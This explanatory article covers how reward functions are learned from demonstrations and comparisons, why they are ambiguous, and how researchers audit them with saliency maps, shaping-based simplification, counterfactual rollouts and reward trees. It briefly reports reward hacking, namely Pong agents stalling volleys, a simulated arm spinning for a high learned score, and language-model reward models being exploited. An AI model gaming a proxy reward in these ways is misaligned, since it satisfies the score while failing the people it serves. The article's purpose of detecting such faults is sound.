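# Explaining and Checking Learned Reward Functions Before Deployment

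## What a learned reward is and what it means for one to be reasonable

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each step of an agent's behaviour or to a whole sequence of steps. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an algorithm improves the agent by trial and error to make the total of these numbers as large as possible. Programmers can write the rule by hand when success is easy to state, as with points in a video game, but for many tasks it is not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The rule would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough version would often reward behaviour that nobody wanted.

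A learned reward is a reward function that an algorithm infers from demonstrations, comparisons or labels. A reward model is the neural network that computes it. Many robots, game-playing agents and language models train on learned rewards, and an agent that trains on a faulty one learns the fault. Catching the fault beforehand requires some idea of what a reasonable reward looks like. This is hard to define because reward functions with very different values can lead to the same behaviour.

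### States, policies and return

In a simple example, a robot moves along a corridor with three positions: A, where it starts, B, in the middle, and G, the goal, where the episode ends. The positions are the states. In A and B the robot has two actions, advance and stay. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions, such as "always advance", and may involve chance. A rollout, or trajectory, is one recorded sequence of behaviour, such as A, B, G. The user wants the robot to reach the goal, so the true reward is 1 for the step into G and 0 for every other step.

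The return of a rollout is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R₀ is the reward for the first step and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that always advances earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A robot that waits at A for one step and then advances earns 0.81. One that goes to B and stays there forever earns 0. The value of a policy, J(π), is its average return, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

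### Two ways of learning a reward

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), posed inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of recovering a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A common version, set out in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. It then looks for weights whose best policy produces the same average feature totals as the expert's demonstrations. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), most algorithms find such weights by repeating two coupled steps. Typically, one step computes a policy for the current weights and the other adjusts the weights to bring that policy closer to the expert's.

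Real experts make mistakes, so many methods assume only that the expert takes better actions more often. The probability of an action a in state s is then proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is the long-run value of taking a and continuing from there. Economists have long used the same model, called dynamic discrete choice, to infer workers' preferences from the jobs they accept. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two formulations are equivalent.

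Learning from comparisons asks less of people, who need only recognise good behaviour when they see it. Christiano and colleagues showed their raters pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Three processes ran side by side: the agent trained on the current reward, the raters compared clips of what it did, and the reward model trained on their answers. To connect answers with rewards the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

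P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over each clip. Equal sums give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 point gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Chess players will recognise the idea from Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings predicts who wins.

Training minimizes a loss, the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the raters' answers. For each comparison, the loss is −log of the probability the model gave to the clip the rater chose. If the model gave a clip a probability of 0.73, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chose that clip and 1.31 when the rater chose the other. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 percent chance that a rater answers at random, because people still make mistakes when the better clip is obvious. They taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons,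 which took less than an hour of human time.

### Why the data never single out one reward

In the corridor, the behaviour of a demonstrator who always advances fits the true reward. It also fits a reward of 100 for entering G, a reward of 1 for every advance, and a reward of 0 for everything, which makes all policies equally good. Ng and Russell called this ambiguity degeneracy and treated it as a key difficulty. More demonstrations of the same behaviour do not remove it.

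One family of alternatives matters more than the rest for anyone who wants to read a reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied the effect of adding a term built from a potential Φ, an arbitrary number attached to each state:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves and s′ is the state it enters. This change is called potential shaping. After discounting, the potential added when the agent enters a state equals the potential subtracted when it leaves, so over a rollout of T steps the middle terms cancel and the total added is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term approaches zero as T grows, or is exactly zero if the rollout ends in a final state, where Φ is 0 by convention. The second term depends only on the starting state, which no policy can alter, so the best policies stay the best. Ng and colleagues also proved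 a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling by a positive factor, can make the best policy no longer best in some environment.

In the corridor, set Φ(B) = 5 and Φ = 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| B to G | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Stay at B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 |

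The rewards in the right-hand column leave the robot's returns unchanged. A robot that always advances earns 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9. A robot that goes to B and stays collects 4.5 and then loses 0.5 at every later step, which after discounting comes to 4.5 − 4.5 = 0. Someone who read only that column would wrongly conclude that the reward encourages the robot to reach the middle of the corridor and punishes it for finishing. Because different rewards can produce the same returns, subtracting one reward from another is a poor way to compare them. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces a distance that ignores shaping.

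How much ambiguity about the reward remains depends on the kind of data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what an unlimited supply of each kind would reveal. They call the remaining ambiguity partial identifiability. Demonstrations by a perfect expert leave the most ambiguity, because the reward may change in any way that keeps the expert's actions optimal. Demonstrations by an expert who errs in the way described above and comparisons between complete rollouts still can't rule out potential shaping.

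Comparisons between fragments of every length are more informative because they determine the reward of every possible step. In the corridor example, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the one-step clip "A to B" a 27 percent chance of beating "B to G" under the true reward and a more than 99.9 percent chance under the shaped reward, so a few dozen answers would tell the two rewards apart. Real data sets determine less. When all clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step changes none of the predicted probabilities, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled their model's outputs to an average of zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that comparisons identify differences in reward only within the range of cases that people compared.

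Skalse and colleagues also found that noisy comparisons carry more information than error-free ones. If a rater errs more often when two rollouts are close in quality, the error rate shows how much better one is than the other, while error-free comparisons show only which is better.

Often the ambiguity does no harm. Most kinds of data are good enough if the reward is used only to compute an optimal policy in the environment the data came from. Flawless comparisons are an exception, because they show which outcome is better but not by how much, and the agent needs both when the environment involves chance. The ambiguity is more serious when the environment changes, as when engineers learn a reward in simulation and use it on a physical robot. For example, suppose an action lands a robot in one of two spots with equal odds. Rewards of 1 and 1 for the two spots have the same average as rewards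 of 3 and −1, so no demonstration in that environment can distinguish them. If the odds shift to 90 and 10 percent, the averages become 1 and 2.6. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, if rewards can depend on where the agent lands, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can have any average value wherever the new environment moves the agent differently from the old one.

Extra assumptions can single out one reward. Economists often fix the reward of one action in every state in advance, and Kang shows that this determines all the other rewards. If the robot's designer sets the reward for staying put to 0 in every state, the −0.5 in the table is ruled out and Φ(B) must be 0. Machine-learning researchers have instead tried to learn the split between reward and potential from the data. Kang finds that this works only under strict conditions, including that the reward depends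 only on the state and that actions move the agent without any randomness. Watching the same people in several environments also helps, as both Skalse and colleagues and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) point out.

All these results assume that people choose according to the formula, and they may not. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters who overlook some differences and fall back on default answers. In that model, the log-odds of a choice equal the rater's attention times the difference in reward, plus a default. With the right set of defaults, any candidate reward fits the answers perfectly, so a larger network or more passively collected labels cannot determine which reward is right.

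### Three standards for a reasonable reward

Researchers can tell little from a reward's values alone, so they judge it by what follows from it. The easiest standard to apply is agreement with human judgments on given cases. A tester collects pairs of rollouts, or pairs of answers from a language model, and counts how often the reward gives the higher score to the one that people prefer. This is a static test, meaning that it checks fixed examples without training a policy against the reward. It needs no access to the true reward, but it covers only the cases in the collection. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) describes a reward learned from human driving that is high for braking whenever the brake indicator on the dashboard is lit. This reward would agree with every recorded drive, even though the indicator never causes a driver to brake.

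A more demanding standard is that the reward should rank policies as the true reward would. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises expected return under one reward but lowers it under the other, so that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) but J₂(π) > J₂(π′). Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's ranking of two cleaning plans. If it counts only the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while the owner values them at 1 and 2.

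This standard is almost impossible to meet if taken literally. Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are hackable unless they rank the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. They grant that the definition is conservative. It counts any reversed pair of policies, including pairs that training would never come near.

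The name comes from reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the learned reward without doing what people wanted. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring only when a policy optimised on the substitute reward earns less true reward than some baseline policy, such as typical human driving. This test is narrower than a reversed pair, and closer to what an operator would notice.

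The remaining standard looks at the result: a policy optimised on the learned reward should have low regret. Regret is how much true reward is lost by following that policy instead of the best one. Lukas, in *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, gives the version that runs from 0 to 1:

regret(π) = (highest J − J(π)) / (highest J − lowest J)

with every J computed from the true reward. In the corridor the highest value is 0.9 and the lowest is 0. The robot that dawdles for one step has a regret of (0.9 − 0.81) / 0.9 = 0.1, and the one that stays at B has a regret of 1.

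A reward that ranks all policies correctly leads to zero regret when a policy fully optimises it, but a reward can also lead to zero regret while ranking some policies wrongly. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who ranks three destinations and a learned reward that swaps the bottom two. The agent goes to the user's favourite, so its regret is zero, but if the way there is blocked, it goes to the place the user likes least. Agreement on given cases guarantees neither a correct ranking nor low regret. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward with low error on its data can still lead to high regret. Users ultimately care about low regret, but measuring it requires a trained policy and a true reward to score that policy with, and before deployment people usually have only the cases.

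### What a bad rollout does and does not reveal

The traditional way to evaluate a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch how the policy behaves. If the robot wanders about, the reward may be wrong, or the training algorithm may have failed to find the behaviour that scores well. Michaud and colleagues note that one often can't tell which from the rollout alone. A good rollout doesn't prove that the reward is right either, as the example of the user with three destinations shows.

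Scoring both the bad behaviour and some known good behaviour with the learned reward can help separate the two explanations. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) did this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* for a simulated arm that should bring its tip to a target. The policy trained on the learned reward folded the arm and spun it. The learned reward gave that policy 45.0 and gave a competent policy, trained on the true reward, only 3.4. Their scores on the true reward were −42.7 and −5.6, respectively. The training had worked, and the reward was at fault. If the competent policy had scored higher on the learned reward, the training would have been suspect. Outside a benchmark there is no policy trained on the true reward, but a recorded human demonstration can take its place. The comparison should use complete rollouts from the same starting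 point, because shaping cancels only under those conditions.

### The main views

Researchers disagree about how to find such faults before anyone relies on the policy. Some explain a finished reward with saliency maps, altered examples or simpler stand-ins; some learn the reward in a form that people can read from the outset; some trace the computation inside the network. All these methods depend on a person recognising a fault when they see it. Others prefer a score, either from static tests, which need cases with known answers, or from the distance to another reward, which needs a trustworthy reference. Still others optimise against the reward and examine the results, which takes more computation and finds only the faults that the search happens to reach. Researchers also disagree about whether the reward is the right thing to inspect. Michaud and colleagues expect human objectives to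 be too complicated to write out by hand, but they also expect that complexity to grow slowly, if at all, as agents improve, while policies could quickly become far more complicated. A fault in the learned reward may therefore be easier to find in the reward itself than in the policy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues suggest that learned rewards are perhaps best seen as aids to training a policy, and not as specifications to optimise. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, offers evidence relevant to both positions. It shows that learned rewards can fail when researchers reuse them to train new policies from scratch, so the success of the policy that trained alongside a reward is weak evidence that the reward is sound. The sharpest disagreement is over whether any check made without optimisation can predict what a policy will do once it has searched hard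 for a high score.

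## Explaining a reward after it has been learned

These methods take a finished reward model and try to show a person what its output depends on. The main argument for them is that a goal can be much simpler than the behaviour that reaches it. Michaud and colleagues borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. A visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict any of the turns, but can predict that the car will end up at the airport. Similarly, an auditor who understands a reward may know what a policy is heading for without being able to follow its individual choices.

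Explaining a reward after it has been learned also has practical advantages. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, point out that training a policy takes a lot of computation in complex environments, so it is a slow way to compare several candidate rewards. Engineers often learn a reward so that they can reuse it in new environments, and training a policy in every one of those is rarely feasible. An explanation needs neither a trained policy nor a trusted reward to compare with. It also lets engineers use any kind of network for the reward. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, say that rewards built in a readable form can perform worse.

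### Heat maps and altered inputs

A saliency map is a picture showing which parts of an input most affect the output. To make one from gradients, a tester feeds the reward network a single transition, meaning the images before and after a step. The tester then computes the derivative of the reward with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the reward changes as that pixel gets brighter. Pixels with large derivatives appear bright on the map. This method works well when each input number has its own meaning, as in a small grid where one pixel is one square.

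In a larger image no single pixel matters much, so Michaud and colleagues used occlusion maps instead. The tester blurs one small region of the image and measures how much the reward changes. Repeating this across the image gives a heat map. The blur removes information about exactly where an object is or, if the input contains several video frames, how it is moving. The researchers also tried four other techniques, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, but these performed poorly on the rewards they studied.

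A saliency map shows which parts of an input the reward network is sensitive to, but not what it computes from them. To test a hypothesis about that computation, a tester can build a counterfactual input by hand, such as a scene with an object missing, and check whether the reward matches the prediction. Michaud and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing them with counterfactual inputs, which takes longer.

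### Rewards that compute the wrong thing

Michaud and colleagues ran what they believed were the first experiments to apply such tools to reward networks. The networks had an easy task, because they were trained on the true rewards for transitions from an expert policy rather than on human judgments. Some of the networks still learned a rule that nobody had intended.

One environment was a grid, drawn as an 11 × 11 greyscale image, with a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the goal block and 0 otherwise. Computing it correctly requires both the earlier and the later image, because the agent hides the block when standing on it, and only the earlier image shows where the block was. Almost all the bright areas of the saliency map were in the later image, so the network could not be following the true rule. The researchers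 guessed that it followed a simpler rule, outputting 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if none was.

Three handmade transitions supported the guess. The output was close to 1 when the goal block was deleted, although the agent had reached nothing. It was close to 0 instead of the correct 1 when there was a block in each corner and the agent was on one of them. It was a large negative number when there were many blocks in the scene.

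The researchers then built an environment called TwoGoals, with a goal block in both corners, and trained policies there on the old learned reward. The reward's values were badly wrong, at about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 everywhere else. Yet the policies earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal hid one of the two blocks and so still scored higher than anything else the agent could do. The fault would matter in an environment that Michaud and colleagues imagine, where touching a certain object removes all goal blocks. An agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn a true return of 0.

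They found a similar shortcut in Atari video games, where the true reward was 1 whenever the player scored. In Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks, the occlusion map was usually brightest around the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it was brightest around the score display. The maps differ because Seaquest updates its display in the same frame as the reward, so a network can predict the reward by detecting a change in those pixels, without reading the digits. Breakout updates its display one step too late for this to work. When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout reward still gave correct values, but the Seaquest reward became noisy.

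The next step was to train policies on each reward, with and without the display. The table gives the true return that they earned.

| Environment | Policy trained on the true reward | Policy trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |

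The returns did not match the heat maps, which suggested that removing the display would damage the Seaquest reward but not the Breakout one. In Seaquest, the policy trained on the learned reward earned 41 percent as much as the policy trained on the true reward with the display, and 58 percent as much without it. In Breakout, the share fell from 39 to 35 percent.

Michaud and colleagues use these results to criticise their own method. Saliency tools treat every change in output as equally important, but some changes affect behaviour far more than others. Multiplying all rewards by a large positive number changes every output without changing the best policy, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may alter few outputs but change the policy completely. The tools therefore flag many harmless differences. They may also miss real faults, and the researchers warn that such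 an audit could give engineers a false sense of security.

### Simplifying the reward before looking at it

Jenner and Gleave, the second of whom had also worked on the 2020 experiments, answered part of this objection. Because potential shaping can disguise a simple reward, they propose running it in reverse: search all the rewards that differ from the learned one only by shaping, choose the simplest, and show that one to the user. Formally, the method looks for

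r′ = the reward r̂ with the lowest cost J(r̂), among all r̂ equivalent to r

A small neural network represents the potential Φ, and gradient descent adjusts it until the cost stops falling. The learned reward can be a black box, since the method only needs to query its values.

The cost J represents how hard a reward is to read, which no single formula captures. Jenner and Gleave tried two. The sparsity cost is the average across transitions of the reward's size, |r|, or of log(1 + |r|). It favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere, which leaves the user few values to inspect. The smoothness cost is the average change in reward from one step to the next, and it favours rewards whose trend a user can follow over time. They suggest computing several versions of the reward in this way and letting the user choose.

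For the misleading shaped reward in the previous section's corridor, the sparsity cost is lowest after adding a potential of 0.9 at A and −4 at B.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Simplified reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| B to G | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Stay at B | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Sum of sizes | 1 | 9 | 0.19 |

The result is equivalent to the true reward, though not identical to it, and is hard to misread because it gives no penalty for advancing and a small penalty for waiting.

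Jenner and Gleave tested their method in a 10 × 10 gridworld with a reward of 1 on a single goal square. They applied three kinds of shaping to this reward, one of them random, and each time the method recovered something close to the original. It did the same for a reward that favoured a particular path to the goal.

Learned rewards were harder to explain. The researchers trained some on synthetic preference comparisons and others with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward function and a policy against each other until the policy's behaviour resembles the demonstrations. The rewards trained on comparisons still looked very noisy after simplification, although the goal square stood out somewhat more. The rewards learned from demonstrations differed even more from the true reward. In mountain car, a control task with a continuous range of positions and speeds, simplification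 made the learned rewards clearly easier to read but did not remove the noise.

When Jenner and Gleave disguised the true mountain car reward with shaping, the method produced clean curves again. Noise that remains in a learned reward after the method is applied is therefore probably error rather than shaping. The error may not matter, because a reward can be wrong in ways that have no effect in the one environment where people will use it. Jenner and Gleave note that a broader notion of equivalence would remove more of the noise but would hide faults that appear when the environment changes. They also warn that shaping can make a task easier or harder for a training algorithm, so two equivalent rewards may produce different policies in practice.

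### Standing in a decision tree for the network

An older approach replaces the network with a readable model. In *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos fitted decision trees to a given reward function. A decision tree predicts a value by applying a series of simple tests to the input. According to Michaud and colleagues, the method then ranks the input features in two ways. Gini importance, which measures how much the tree's tests on a feature improve its predictions, ranks the features for the whole environment. LIME, which fits a simple model to small variations of one input, ranks them for a single state. Russell and Santos argue that if the two rankings agree well, users can trust these features as an explanation of the reward.

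Michaud and colleagues object that the network may have faults that the simpler model does not reproduce. This could happen in their own gridworld, where "the agent covers the goal" and "no goal is visible" are always either both true or both false on ordinary transitions. A tree that tested only whether the agent covers the goal would match the network perfectly on those transitions without reproducing its fault. Jenner and Gleave add that a fitted tree is usually not equivalent to the reward it stands for, whereas their simplified reward is equivalent by construction.

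### How much a heat map can prove

Someone has to interpret a tree or a heat map before it explains anything, and the interpretation can be wrong. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how reinforcement learning researchers used saliency maps. The maps were of policies rather than rewards, but the same reasoning applies. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that drew conclusions about an agent from such maps, with 46 claims in all. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not have been tested, such as the claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

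Atrey and colleagues then tested three such hypotheses with versions of Atari games that let them move objects and change the score. Breakout agents are known for digging a tunnel through the bricks and sending the ball behind them. One agent's saliency map was bright around the tunnel. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the bright area should have followed the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, but it grew weaker or stronger depending on the tunnel's location.

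In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes hurt the agent's play, to different degrees, while the maps stayed nearly the same. The last hypothesis, suggested by visual inspection, was that the agent watches for enemies that come close. But across 1,000 frames the researchers found no consistent link between an enemy's distance and its brightness on the map, and moving the enemies had almost no effect either.

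Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. They recommend first stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and what behaviour should follow, then changing the game to see whether that behaviour occurs. Michaud and colleagues took this approach when they deleted goal blocks from the grid. The method is laborious because a person has to think of and build each counterfactual.

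### Counterfactual trajectories

Wehner and colleagues automated that work and applied it to behaviour rather than single images. In their example, a car that drives straight ahead receives a reward of 4. This number means little on its own, but if the user also sees that the car would have received 2 for swerving towards the other lane, they can form a hypothesis about what the reward penalises.

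A counterfactual trajectory explanation consists of two partial rollouts and the average reward per step that the learned reward gives to each:

{(t_org, r̄_org), (t_cf, r̄_cf)}

The original rollout, t_org, comes from a policy trained on the reward. The counterfactual, t_cf, starts in the same state and continues with different actions. The environment generates both, so the counterfactual is always possible, which is not guaranteed when a tester edits an image. A pair of rollouts can also show how the reward treats multi-step plans.

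Most of the countless possible counterfactuals are uninteresting. Wehner and colleagues collected nine criteria for a good counterfactual from earlier research. Their method satisfies three of these automatically and scores each pair on the other six. In the table, R is the average reward of a partial rollout.

| Criterion | What it favours | How the method measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in reward | Size of R(t_org) − R(t_cf) |
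| Proximity | Similar rollouts | Average gap between each step and the closest step in the other rollout, taking the larger of the two directions |
| Diversity | Pairs unlike those already shown | Differences in length and starting time, and whether the counterfactual is better or worse than the original |
| State importance | Starting points where the choice of action matters | Sum of π(a) log π(a) over the policy's action probabilities, which is high when the policy strongly prefers one action |
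| Realisticness | Behaviour that training on this reward might produce | R(t_cf) − R(t_org) |
| Sparsity | Short rollouts that are easy to compare | Combined length of the two |

The method rescales each score to between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted sum. Validity conflicts with proximity and sparsity, because a short detour close to the original seldom changes the reward much. The measure of realisticness is debatable, since it treats a rollout as likely just because the reward model scores it highly.

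To find good pairs, Wehner and colleagues adapted Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that programs for games such as Go use to choose moves. Starting from one state of the original rollout, the search grows a tree of possible continuations, in which each branch is an action and one extra action means "stop here". It repeats four steps:

1. Selection: pick a continuation that still has untried actions, balancing those that have scored well against those the search has rarely visited.
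2. Expansion: add one untried action.
3. Simulation: take random actions until the episode ends or the stop action comes up, which has a 35 percent chance at each step, and score the resulting pair on the six criteria.
4. Back-propagation: use that score to update the estimates for every branch that led to it.

After ten rounds, the search chooses the action with the best estimate and starts again from the next state, until the counterfactual is complete. It runs from every state in the original rollout and keeps the best pair overall. An alternative called deviate and continue needs less computation. It takes three steps that depart from the original and then follows the policy. The baseline generates counterfactuals from random actions.

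### What a network learned from the explanations

The test used Emergency, a 6 × 6 gridworld representing a burning building with seven people to rescue and a fire extinguisher in one corner. Over 75 steps, the true reward was 10 for each person saved and 1 for each step spent using the extinguisher. The researchers trained an expert on this reward, recorded 1,000 demonstrations, and learned a new reward from them with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Each method then produced 1,000 explanations of the learned reward.

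The evaluation used a small neural network instead of human readers. The network was trained on 800 explanations. It received 46 hand-designed features of each rollout, such as how many people the agent saved and how far it stayed from the extinguisher, and predicted the average reward of each rollout and the difference in reward between the two rollouts. It was scored by the correlation between its predictions and the learned reward's actual values on new explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023), a master's thesis that preceded the paper, gives the exact figures for a test set drawn from all three methods.

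| Method | Correlation, single rollouts | Correlation, differences | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo search | 0.60 | 0.59 | 14.86 |
| Deviate and continue | 0.51 | 0.53 | 5.46 |
| Random actions | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The network clearly learned more from optimised explanations than from random ones, but a correlation of 0.60 means its predictions account for only about 36 percent of the variation in reward. When the test explanations came from the same method as the training ones, the correlation was at least 0.95 for all three methods, so the network mostly learned to predict reward for one style of rollout. A third of the mixed test set was in that style, so the figures in the table may overstate how well the network predicts reward for other styles.

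The researchers also varied the weights of the criteria. The network learned more from explanations that put more weight on validity, while the weight on sparsity made little difference. Wehner and colleagues caution that people, who can keep only a few features in mind, may well need short rollouts. When the researchers replaced the network with a linear model, the correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.4, and deviate and continue did better than the Monte Carlo search. Wehner also concedes that nobody could show a user 800 examples, though people may need fewer.

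The experiment measured how well people could predict the learned reward, which is different from finding its faults. The researchers knew the true reward in Emergency, but they did not test whether the explanations revealed where the learned reward differed from it. Comparing partial rollouts is also vulnerable to shaping, because shaping cancels only over complete rollouts. In the corridor, comparing a move from A to B with waiting at A would mislead a user just as the shaped values do. Simplifying the reward first, as Jenner and Gleave propose, should reduce this problem.

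### From gridworlds to language models

Later work on counterfactual rollouts has mostly explained policies and taken the reward for granted. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that compare the reward from an agent's actual sequence of actions with the reward from an alternative. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) uses such comparisons to check an agent's route. In Acrobot, a simulated swinging arm, every alternative took longer than the route the paper's method selected, which suggests that the agent had chosen well. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the idea to agents with continuous actions. These explanations all depend on the reward being right. The settings are also still simple. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) says that counterfactuals in reinforcement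 learning have been applied only in environments like gridworlds and Atari games.

Researchers have developed this idea further for rewards that score text. Wehner suggested in 2023 that counterfactual sentences could explain the reward models used to train language models. Text is easier to alter than a simulated building, because a language model can rewrite any answer and there is no environment to reset. Jiang and colleagues took a similar approach in 2024, altering answers along a list of attributes chosen in advance and recording when the reward model's preference changed.

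A rewrite meant to change one attribute of an answer often changes others. *RATE* (2024), a method for estimating how much an attribute affects the reward, corrects for this by rewriting the answer twice. If the first rewrite makes the answer more formal, the second makes it informal again, and the method compares the rewards of the two rewrites. Both have been through the rewriter, so its side effects should largely cancel.

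He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, dropped the fixed list of attributes and trained a language model to write the explanations. Given two answers to the same prompt, the language model names specific behaviours that might explain why the reward model scored one higher, such as ending with a summary. To test each behaviour, a rewriter adds it to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the reward, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower it. The team used the results to train the language model to prefer behaviours that passed both tests over those that did not.

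Across three reward models, 38 to 48 percent of the trained explainers' proposals passed both ways, compared with 19 to 23 percent for Jiang and colleagues' method and 35 to 38 percent for GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model used without special training. The trained explainers did better, but more than half of their proposals still failed a test they had been trained to pass. Even a pass is not conclusive, because the rewriter may have changed something else along with the named behaviour.

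He and colleagues also used the explanations to repair the reward model. They collected behaviours that seemed unrelated to the quality of an answer, inserted them into answers that people had rejected, and trained the model to keep preferring the better answer. This reduced reward hacking on benchmarks and largely preserved the model's general ability to judge answers. The explainer can identify what raises the score, but the repair requires a separate judgment about which of those behaviours should not count.

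## Learning a reward in a form people can read

Heat maps and fitted decision trees are separate from the reward they describe, so they can misdescribe it. Some researchers therefore restrict the reward itself to a readable form, such as a small tree of yes-or-no tests or a weighted sum of named scores. The auditor then reads the same rule that the policy is trained on. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) add in *Reward Learning with Trees* that a learned reward is especially worth reading because it both summarises people's preferences and causes the agent's behaviour. But the restriction may make the reward less accurate, and even a tree or weighted sum can become too large to read.

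### Reward trees

A reward tree sorts each step of a rollout into one of several groups, called leaves, and gives every step in a leaf the same reward. Each test on the way to a leaf compares one feature of the step, such as the distance to the goal, with a threshold. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, showed how to learn such a tree from comparisons. Gradient descent does not work here, because a step's reward jumps when the step moves to another leaf. Their method has four stages instead:

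1. Estimate a return for each complete rollout, with higher estimates for rollouts that people preferred more often.
2. Spread each estimate evenly over the steps of the rollout. The reward of a leaf is the average over all the steps that fall into it.
3. Grow the tree by splitting one leaf at a time, choosing the feature and threshold that most improve the fit.
4. Prune the tree by merging leaves, and keep the size with the lowest total of prediction error and a fixed charge per leaf.

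*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023), a later account of the approach, uses a penalty of 0.005 per leaf, so an extra leaf must correct roughly one comparison in 200 to be kept.

Suppose a delivery robot should slow down before it reaches its charging dock. A user watches two rollouts of four steps each and prefers the first. Stage 1 gives the rollouts estimated returns of 4 and 0, or 1 and 0 per step. The tree first tests whether the dock is at least 2 metres away. If the dock is closer, the tree then tests whether the robot's speed is at least 0.5 metres per second.

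| Leaf | Steps in rollout 1 | Steps in rollout 2 | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the dock | 2 | 2 | (2 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 0.5 |
| Near and fast | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Near and slow | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The tree scores the first rollout at 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 3 and the second at 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 = 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this difference of 2 gives an 88 percent chance that the user prefers the first. Someone reading the tree can see that it rewards slowing down near the dock, and that it also gives 0.5 for every step far from the dock, because the good rollout started there too.

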